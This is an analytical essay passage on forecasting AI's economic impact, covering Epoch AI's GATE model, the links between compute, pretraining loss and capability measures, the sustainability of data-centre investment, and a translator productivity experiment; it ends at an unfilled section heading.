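Benzell and Fradkin focused on saving. In GATE, one household makes every decision for the world, but full automation would move nearly all income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Benzell would rather let the user set the saving rate directly, as he had suggested to Epoch AI a year earlier. He thinks the household's preferences add little beyond a saving rate that is hard to interpret.

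### Epoch AI's own warnings

Epoch AI does not present GATE's results as forecasts, and its documentation warns that they can contain errors when the computer fails to find the best plan. The paper lists other gaps, including the supply of training data and any new tasks that people might take up. GATE holds TFP constant partly because, if AI could also speed up general research, growth would accelerate without limit under many parameter settings and the planner's problem would be very hard to solve.

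GATE is weakest near full automation. Training is valuable in the model mainly because it expands the set of tasks AI can do, so the planner stops training once AI can do them all. In reality, developers might keep training systems for work that no person can do. The model produces growth of 30 percent a year close to full automation, where Epoch AI expects its predictions to be poor.

Some of the people who built GATE expected much slower change than the default run shows. Erdil, who began the project, and Matthew Barnett, who helped set the inputs, compared their views in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation recorded the same spring. Erdil guessed it would be about 35 years before growth stayed above 5 percent for a couple of years, so he did not expect 30 percent within ten years. Barnett guessed 10 to 15 years for the same threshold, and was only 70 to 80 percent sure that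 AI as good as people at everything would bring growth above 30 percent.

Erdil's main reason was that AI had improved much less at planning and carrying out everyday tasks than at mathematics. Progress on long tasks has sped up since then. He also doubted that AI companies' revenue could keep growing so fast. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* points out that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, reached $800 billion in 2000 and then grew about a tenth as fast.

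### Which results come from compute

According to GATE's documentation, the most important inputs are the compute needed for AI to do all tasks, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to chip and algorithm research. These affect how soon AI can do a given share of tasks. How much the economy has grown by then depends mostly on the production function.

A rough calculation with the default values separates the effect of the production function from that of compute growth. Digital workers need so little compute on easy tasks that AI supplies almost unlimited labour for them, and people move to the remaining tasks. The labour input is then 1.3 times what people alone would supply when AI can do 10 percent of tasks, and 2.5 times when it can do 30 percent. This increase of almost 90 percent would be the same if a forecaster had simply assumed that AI could do 30 percent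 of tasks. If compute grows fast enough for the change to happen in three years, output grows by 15 to 24 percent a year, depending on how quickly ordinary capital catches up. Spread over twelve years, the same change adds only 3.5 to 5.5 percent a year. The 20 percent growth in the default run therefore requires both very fast growth in compute and a production function in which the remaining tasks hold back output only moderately.

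Growth of 30 percent around full automation comes more from the growth model. Once AI can do every task, the economy can manufacture labour as it does machines, so a shortage of people no longer limits growth. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from the same mechanism. A forecaster who simply assumed a date for full automation would also get explosive growth after it, but GATE adds a reason for the date.

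The $25 trillion budget depends on a link from compute to capability, because the planner spends the money to bring automation forward. But the budget is that large because the planner has certainty and foresight, as the large drop when investors are uncertain shows, and these assumptions have nothing to do with scaling laws.

This link also makes GATE useful for questions about policy. A user can cap training runs or tax chips and see how the whole economy changes. For example, a government that limited the largest training run to 100,000 times its 2025 size in effective compute would hold automation at half of all tasks under the default inputs. But that answer comes directly from a straight line that Epoch AI drew between two uncertain thresholds. Benzell and Fradkin thought the detailed treatment of chips and algorithms mattered less than this curve, and Benzell wished Epoch AI had put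 more thought into the curve.

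## How well compute predicts capability

One way to judge a mapping like GATE's from compute to AI capability is to check how closely measured capability has followed compute so far.

Researchers mostly measure ability with METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the horizon, measured at a 50 percent success rate, doubles every four to seven months. At the start of 2026, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein. Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that Epoch AI's trend for the best ECI score is 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to about sixteen months of progress.

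Training compute grows about fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 17 months. Over those 17 months, the time horizon grows five- to twentyfold and the best ECI score rises by about 24 points. A forecaster who trusts these ratios can use projected chip spending to predict capability.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic, a company building coding agents, used the same recipe to train models at four sizes, each with about ten times the compute of the one before. Their loss on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that split text differently. The three tenfold increases cut the loss by 10, 9 and 4 percent. Because the recipe stayed the same, compute is the likely cause, and a scaling law predicts such shrinking gains.

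In the same runs, Magic's third model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. A forecaster who knew both companies' chips but not their methods would have been wrong about one of them by a factor of 50 in effective compute. Effective compute grows 14-fold a year, so that error equals about a year and a half of progress. That is serious in a forecast for 2028 but tolerable in one for 2040.

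The ratio of capability to compute has also changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to four measures and finds a clear speed-up in three: ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The speed-up began in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match, so a line fitted to earlier data would have been much too shallow.

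Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute spent on running models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that Anthropic was late to adopt the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. If so, the date of each speed-up depended on when the company adopted a method, which is hard to infer from its chip purchases.

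### What rose alongside compute

Developers who bought more chips also hired more people, collected better data and improved their algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast these inputs have grown. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, depending on who measures it and how much of the development process they count. When all the inputs grow at steady rates, many explanations fit a trend in capability equally well, which economists call an identification problem.

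A small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose the time horizon depends on compute and algorithms only:

growth in ln(horizon) = a × growth in ln(compute) + c × growth in ln(algorithmic efficiency)

Compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and the horizon doubles every seven months. Two very different pairs of values for a and c fit those facts exactly:

| | Compute explains everything (a = 0.74, c = 0) | Algorithms explain most of it (a = 0.20, c = 0.79) |
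|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at present | 7 months | 7 months |
| If compute growth slows from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year | 14 months | 8 months |
| If compute stops growing | The horizon stops growing | 10 months |

Data from the period of steady growth cannot show which of the two columns is right, and the columns disagree on the question that a government considering chip controls needs answered. The right-hand column may also overstate the contribution of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and 90 percent on experiments. If finding better algorithms takes that much compute, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress too.

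Economists usually separate the effects of different inputs by finding a case in which one changed and the others did not. Whitfill and Wu tried this with changes in the relative price of staff and experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. Patel and Han (2026) instead ran experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained combinations of the published model recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or not quite a doubling each year.

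Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's, and the gains at that size may not carry over to larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold in the largest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the point with invented numbers: a design that activates only part of the network for each input might save 10 percent of the compute in a small run and make a large one four times as efficient. Small experiments would then miss most of the benefit. Estimates from the largest models have a different weakness, because they rely on observational data and strong statistical assumptions. According to Epoch AI, relaxing some of those assumptions could change the estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

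Effective compute is a less reliable input to a macroeconomic model than its units suggest. Modellers can count chips, but they infer the contribution of algorithmic progress from the same capability trends that they then use it to predict.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining loss is a step between compute and capability that outsiders rarely see. In November 2026 Pachocki published it for 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). These losses are equivalent to giving the right fragment a 37 percent chance every time for GPT-3.5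 and a 40 percent chance for GPT-4. At a loss of about 0.76, equivalent to 47 percent, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute removes less loss than the one before, as in Magic's runs.

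Using the scaling law to infer compute growth from falls in loss shows how far the record departs from a steady compute trend. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, no floor and a starting loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 in a year implies that effective compute grew about 1.6-fold, and a fall of 0.156 implies about 45-fold. Growth of 14-fold, the usual estimate, would have produced a fall of 0.11. A model using that estimate would have been too optimistic about OpenAI's loss for three years and then too pessimistic. A floor above zero makes both implied growth rates higher, the second enormously so.

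*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the most ordinary explanation. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research all at once and began to use compute it could not use before. If so, compute could still be a cause of progress, because the amount of effective compute used in pretraining would explain both the long pause and the jump. A forecast based on how many chips a company owns would still fail. The explanation also implies that the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has worked through the backlog. The decline must slow eventually in any case, because at 0.156 a year a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in under five years, and no model can predict code perfectly.

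Measurement could also explain part of the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would raise their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov's work on open models eases this concern somewhat, because his results barely changed when he swapped code for web text. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Until a developer publishes one, outsiders can only infer how much of the fall compute explains.

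### From loss to ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave much of capability unexplained. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. ECI growth sped up over the same period. Then in 2026 the loss curve bent sharply, while ECI and METR's own index, MCI, stayed on trend. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, so a better pretrained model need not score proportionally higher (reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

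Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their release dates and the loss of their underlying pretrained models. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75) came from something other than lower loss. He is unsure whether this holds for closed frontier models.

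Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also need compute, so the other half depends on chips too. But its relation to compute is different, and a model whose only compute variable is the size of the largest training run can't represent it. Such a model could still do well over ten or fifteen years if the pauses and jumps cancel out. They may not cancel out over the three to five years of an ordinary budget forecast, and the modeller can't know in advance whether the forecast will be too high or too low.

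It is also hard to know which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody predicted the losses at which existing abilities would appear.

### When better AI improves the algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues replace the single compute variable with a small system. In their basic model, capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and both human researchers and AI capability improve algorithmic efficiency. Compute stays fixed, so any acceleration has to come from the feedback loop between capability and algorithmic efficiency.

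Whether the loop feeds itself depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. Progress speeds up without extra staff or chips if:

(effect of efficiency on further discovery) + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The first term is usually well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose it is 0.4, and the other two are 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8, and progress gradually slows. If better AI raised the second term from 0.8 to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

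Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to data, using ECI to measure capability. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, or 60 percent of what the loop needs. This estimate relies on reported speedups of engineers, which tend to be overstated. However, they also find that the gain per point has been rising lately, and they don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

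Crossing it once would not guarantee a lasting acceleration. Suppose training depends on two algorithms, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that algorithm's compute use tenfold makes training only 1.8 times as efficient, and cutting it to zero would only double the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A steep fall in loss that later flattens, as gw expects OpenAI's to do, would look much the same from outside. It would be a mistake for a twenty-year projection to treat either one as a permanent change in the growth rate.

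Tadepalli sets a stricter condition in a model that breaks AI research into tasks. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough for progress to accelerate on its own, because neither can substitute for the other, just as more copies of a weak researcher cannot do the work of a brilliant one. His central estimates of the returns to capability and efficiency are 3.45 and 1.07, and each must exceed 1. When he allows for uncertainty in the inputs, a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The result therefore depends heavily on algorithmic efficiency, the part of effective compute that researchers measure worst.

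None of these results includes GATE's loop from output back to spending on chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that adding that loop requires estimates of five more elasticities, one of which is the response of capability to training compute.

### Narrow and broad capability

Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without GDP doing the same, which gives macroeconomists a further reason for care. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability has to grow for the feedback loop between AI and algorithmic progress to continue. AI could become superhuman at optimising training code while improving slowly at managing a building site, perhaps because nobody has the data to teach it. GATE ranks all tasks on one scale of compute, so in that model a burst of effective compute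 always affects the rest of the economy too.

Cunningham and colleagues call their division a strong simplification, since gains in coding and mathematics do have economic value and may spread to other work. The evidence so far leans towards uneven progress. The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts at an unusual machine-learning problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI has only about a year of earlier data for that test, which makes a change hard to detect.

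AI performance on real work inside AI companies also seems to lag behind test performance. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own staff's use, at 80 percent reliability. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 to 35 months at the pace Tadepalli gives. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would make the lag longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

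### How the forecasts scored

Forecasters who assume capability will grow have a record that others can check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of predictions, including his own formal forecasts for a research panel called LEAP. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, did worst.

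| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
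| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most on both tests, but he still expected much slower progress than occurred. For the last row, he had given a 7 percent chance of success by the end of 2027. AI company leaders were the main group to expect progress too early, though only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months. The scenario *AI 2027* was also fairly accurate, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed it described. However, it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be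 earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd traces his misses to early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Compute would not have helped him choose, since training compute had grown at much the same pace before and after the change. Extending the most recent trend in ability worked, and an economist who assumes a capability path can do that without modeling chips. The record is therefore strong evidence against holding capability fixed, but much weaker evidence for compute-centric models.

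It is also one short period that began just after AI progress sped up, which favours forecasters who expected fast progress. Most of the surprises were in mathematics and code. Macroeconomists care about GDP and employment, and Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on either by now. An economist who had assumed that AI would stay at its early-2025 abilities would have made larger errors than the superforecasters on every test in the table, but would have got the last 18 months of GDP about right.

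## Whether compute and investment can keep growing

A compute-centric forecast needs both a link from compute to capability and a forecast of compute itself, so the forecaster has to judge how long the present growth in compute can last.

### Where the growth comes from

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by chip speed and training time. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips has grown 1.69-fold a year, chip speed 1.41-fold and training time 1.53-fold. The growth in compute can also be split into the cost of a run, which has risen 3.5-fold a year, and price-performance, which has risen 49 percent a year.

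That 49 percent is an average over an uneven period. Epoch AI found that price-performance improved by only 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Its range for the average is 36 to 66 percent, so after five years a dollar would buy between 4.7 and 12.6 times as much computation. The data stop at the end of 2025, before the price rises of 2026.

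Training time will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI calculates that training runs for the largest language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It argues that a run of more than about nine months is a poor use of chips, because better hardware and methods arrive during the run. On the present trend, runs would reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). If run length then stayed constant and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. To keep the fivefold pace, developers would have to increase the value of the chips in each run about 3.4-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold now.

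### How long spending can keep its pace

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of US GDP. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, has grown by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If all data-centre investment grew at that rate and nominal GDP grew by 5 percent a year, investment would pass 3 percent of GDP in about five months. The table extends this calculation and adds the faster spending growth needed for compute purchases to grow fourfold or fivefold a year, if price-performance keeps improving by 49 percent a year.

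| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute bought | Time to 5% of GDP | Time to 10% | Time to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (recent rate) | 2.5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 3.4-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |

Total US investment is now about a quarter of GDP. Some of the $840 billion would have been invested without the AI boom, and Furman estimates the excess over the earlier trend at 1.3 percent of GDP. Starting from that figure delays the dates in the first row by about sixteen months and the other dates by less. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has already fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, as AI investment has grown.

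The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world total for a few years by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20 percent and they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute cannot grow much faster than the industry's. Chip sales, measured in computing power, are growing 2.5-fold a year.

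Extrapolating Anthropic's spending gives a similar date. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that pace, Anthropic alone would be spending 2.5 percent of US GDP around the end of 2028, the same share as the whole data-centre boom today.

Epoch AI concludes that fourfold growth could continue beyond this point only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth. A forecaster who extends today's compute trend into the 2030s is therefore assuming an economic boom. This is a serious problem for a forecast that doesn't model the economy, such as the AI Futures Project's. Without a boom, compute would grow more slowly, but it need not stop growing. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for some years, and new chips would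 keep improving.

### Investment in 2026

Federal Reserve staff attribute the sharp rise in data-centre investment to current and expected demand for AI services, and think investment will probably rise further as work on many announced sites intensifies (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). AI investment is hard to measure because company accounts mix it with other spending. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, also warn that reported capital spending could increasingly understate the total, because the largest companies now lease more of their data centres.

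*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) finds that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and projects over $800 billion for 2026. It also estimates, from a database of planned projects, that US data centres will need $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. That is 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification or motorways took.

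Greenstein, an economist who studies the internet industry, doubts it. In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (2026), he points out that a later version of the same paper gives nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2 percent of GDP. He considers half that share, or 1.6 percent, plausible. Furman expects investment above the old trend to reach that level by the end of 2026, although the two economists may not count the same things.

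Even the $10.3 trillion scenario is a sharp slowdown compared with a compute-centric forecast. If investment kept growing by 70 percent a year from its present level, the total would reach $10.3 trillion early in 2030. A forecaster who finds Van Nieuwerburgh's total too high should also reject any projection in which compute keeps growing fivefold a year to 2032.

Anthropic's accounts show how much of this spending depends on future customers. According to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion in future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That sum equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It would pay for 22 years of compute at the present rate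 of spending, but only two and a half if spending kept quadrupling every year.

### Chips, power and sites

Turning money into compute takes time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in 2025 chip makers ran short of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor. Memory now makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70 percent of the world's main type of memory chip. Carollo and colleagues find that prices for data-centre inputs and software have risen enough to raise US inflation. The hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent by May 2026. If such prices stay high, a dollar will buy less compute than the 49 percent trend implies.

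The supply of AI chips can also respond quickly. The total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though demand still exceeds supply.

Power and construction respond more slowly. Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario has companies completing 183 gigawatts by 2032. A 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 homes, so 183 gigawatts would use as much as about 155 million homes, more than the United States has. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a company that decides to expand in late 2026 gets the compute in late 2028. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta plans one with 3.7 million by January 2028. At that pace, the size of the largest site would grow about 2.2-fold a year, less than half the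 trend in training compute, so developers will have to spread their largest runs over several sites to stay on that trend.

On 3 November 2026 US voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports economists' concern that the backlash threatens a critical source of US investment. States are also reconsidering the tax breaks they once offered, and Nevada has trimmed its own (Henderson (2026), in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*). Local votes probably delay construction more than they prevent it, because developers can build elsewhere, but statewide restrictions would matter much more.

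### Who pays

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five companies' capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. They would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

So far investors have supplied the money for more compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. Those lenders accepted about 5.75 percent interest, while the lenders of the other $4.5 billion, who have no such protection and are repaid last, asked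 for 8.5 percent. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

That conclusion is reasonable for the next year or two, but it does not extend to all of Anthropic's plans, because the debt is about 6 percent of the company's $895 billion of commitments. Broadcom guarantees debt on chips that it also earns money from, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and the guarantor together. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements make risks more correlated and harder to see, and that long-term debt now depends on the credit of a few tenants and on hardware that ages quickly.

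### Why economists would make investment endogenous

All these commitments rest on expected revenue. A company buys chips because it expects customers to pay for what the chips make possible, so a forecaster cannot settle compute first and work out revenue afterwards. A small model with made-up numbers shows the difference. All growth rates are logarithmic:

growth in spending = growth in revenue

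growth in compute = growth in spending + h

growth in revenue = b × growth in compute + a

Here h is the improvement in price-performance, b is how strongly revenue responds to compute, and a covers everything else that raises revenue, such as wider adoption. Solving the three equations together gives:

growth in compute = (a + h) / (1 − b)

With h at 0.4 (49 percent a year), b at 0.5 and a at 0.3, compute grows 4.1-fold a year and revenue 2.7-fold. If firms find fewer uses for AI than they expected and a falls to 0.15, compute growth drops to 3.0-fold and revenue growth to 2.0-fold, and capability growth slows too. A forecaster who had fixed compute growth at 4.1-fold would put revenue growth at 2.3-fold, missing half of the slowdown in revenue growth and all of the slowdown in compute growth.

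Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can operate within one company and speed up AI progress before it visibly affects GDP. In their model, revenue pays for data and for compute used in training and research. Anthropic's results suggest that the loop is still working but has weakened. Its revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the quarter before. The third-quarter rate is equivalent to 4.7-fold growth a year, slightly faster than the growth in its spending on compute.

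An endogenous model still needs a realistic account of how investors decide, because real investors can lose confidence, unlike GATE's planner with its $25 trillion budget. According to Soto and colleagues, a marked slowdown in investment could reflect lower expected returns, demand that suppliers have already met, or tighter financing.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate the immediate effect of such a reversal on growth. If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The effect is small because roughly three-quarters of the extra data-centre spending goes on imports. But the simulation covers only lost demand and leaves out AI's effect on productivity. It therefore omits the output lost if AI improves more slowly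 in later years, which is the main loss in a compute-centric model.

### What a compute slowdown would do to capability

Whitfill, a co-author of the Cunningham paper, estimated that cost in units of AI ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two assumptions. METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, and developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Once algorithmic progress has adjusted to the growth in experiments, the two assumptions give:

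growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 percent more effective compute. The ratio λ/β is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more experimental compute. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, so does growth in the horizon.

To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same methods at every size. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in the horizon within each family, and 95 percent after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers used compute. They call this limited evidence because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off in the largest models.

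They estimate γ at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. The table combines this multiplier with the growth rates above to show how different paths of spending would affect AI progress. The last column gives the time AI would need to go from tasks that take a person a working day to tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours.

| Path of AI spending | Yearly growth in compute | Horizon doubles every | From a day to a month |
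|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.4-fold a year | 5-fold | 6 months | 2.1 years |
| Grows 1.7-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 10 months | 3.7 years |
| Grows only as fast as GDP | 1.6-fold | 21 months | 7.7 years |

Whitfill and colleagues base their own forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI can complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the compute trend continues. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches them after the slowdown has begun. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays are longer, and the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

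Whitfill and colleagues treat it as a fact that the horizon had grown at a constant rate, but Epoch AI found that growth sped up from 2024. They also assume that only a shortage of compute, never of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips. Adding human researchers to their model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI that replaced researchers could make a much larger difference. The METR paper that introduced the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts that a compute limit would slow progress only somewhat, because companies would put more money into algorithms. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once the horizon reaches tens of hours. If that happens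 before spending slows, the delays could be much shorter than Whitfill and colleagues calculate.

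## How far greater capability raises output

Knowing exactly what AI will be able to do in 2035 would not be enough to forecast how much it will add to GDP. Scaling laws predict a model's error, and tests such as METR's time horizon measure what a model can do on its own. To use the task formula, we also need to know how much faster a paid worker finishes a job when the model improves.

### Model size and translators' speed

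To measure this, the Yale economist Merali paid 300 professional translators to work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic (*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2024). Each first translated a text without help, as a test of their skill. They then translated five more texts, each taking about ten minutes. Most used one of 13 language models, assigned at random, and a control group used none. Three experienced translators graded every text, and a grade of 6 or more out of 7 earned a bonus.

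Translators with a model took 414 seconds per text on average, compared with 601 seconds for the control group. Among those with a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute cut the time by 12.3 percent and raised the grade by a quarter of a point. Earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, rose by 16.1 percent. Slower translators saved 21.1 percent of their time per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9 percent for faster ones. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, so these figures probably include some algorithmic progress.

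Merali put the results into Acemoglu's formula and estimated that AI would raise US productivity by 6.9 percent over a decade, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Better models explain the smaller part of the gap. Merali used a gain of 61 percent per task instead of 27, a factor of 2.3, and about half of that comes from models that already existed in 2024. The larger factor, 4.3, comes from assuming that firms would profit from automating every exposed task instead of 23 percent of them. That assumption is reasonable for language work, since running the models for all the translators cost less than a dollar in total.

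### Consultants, analysts and managers

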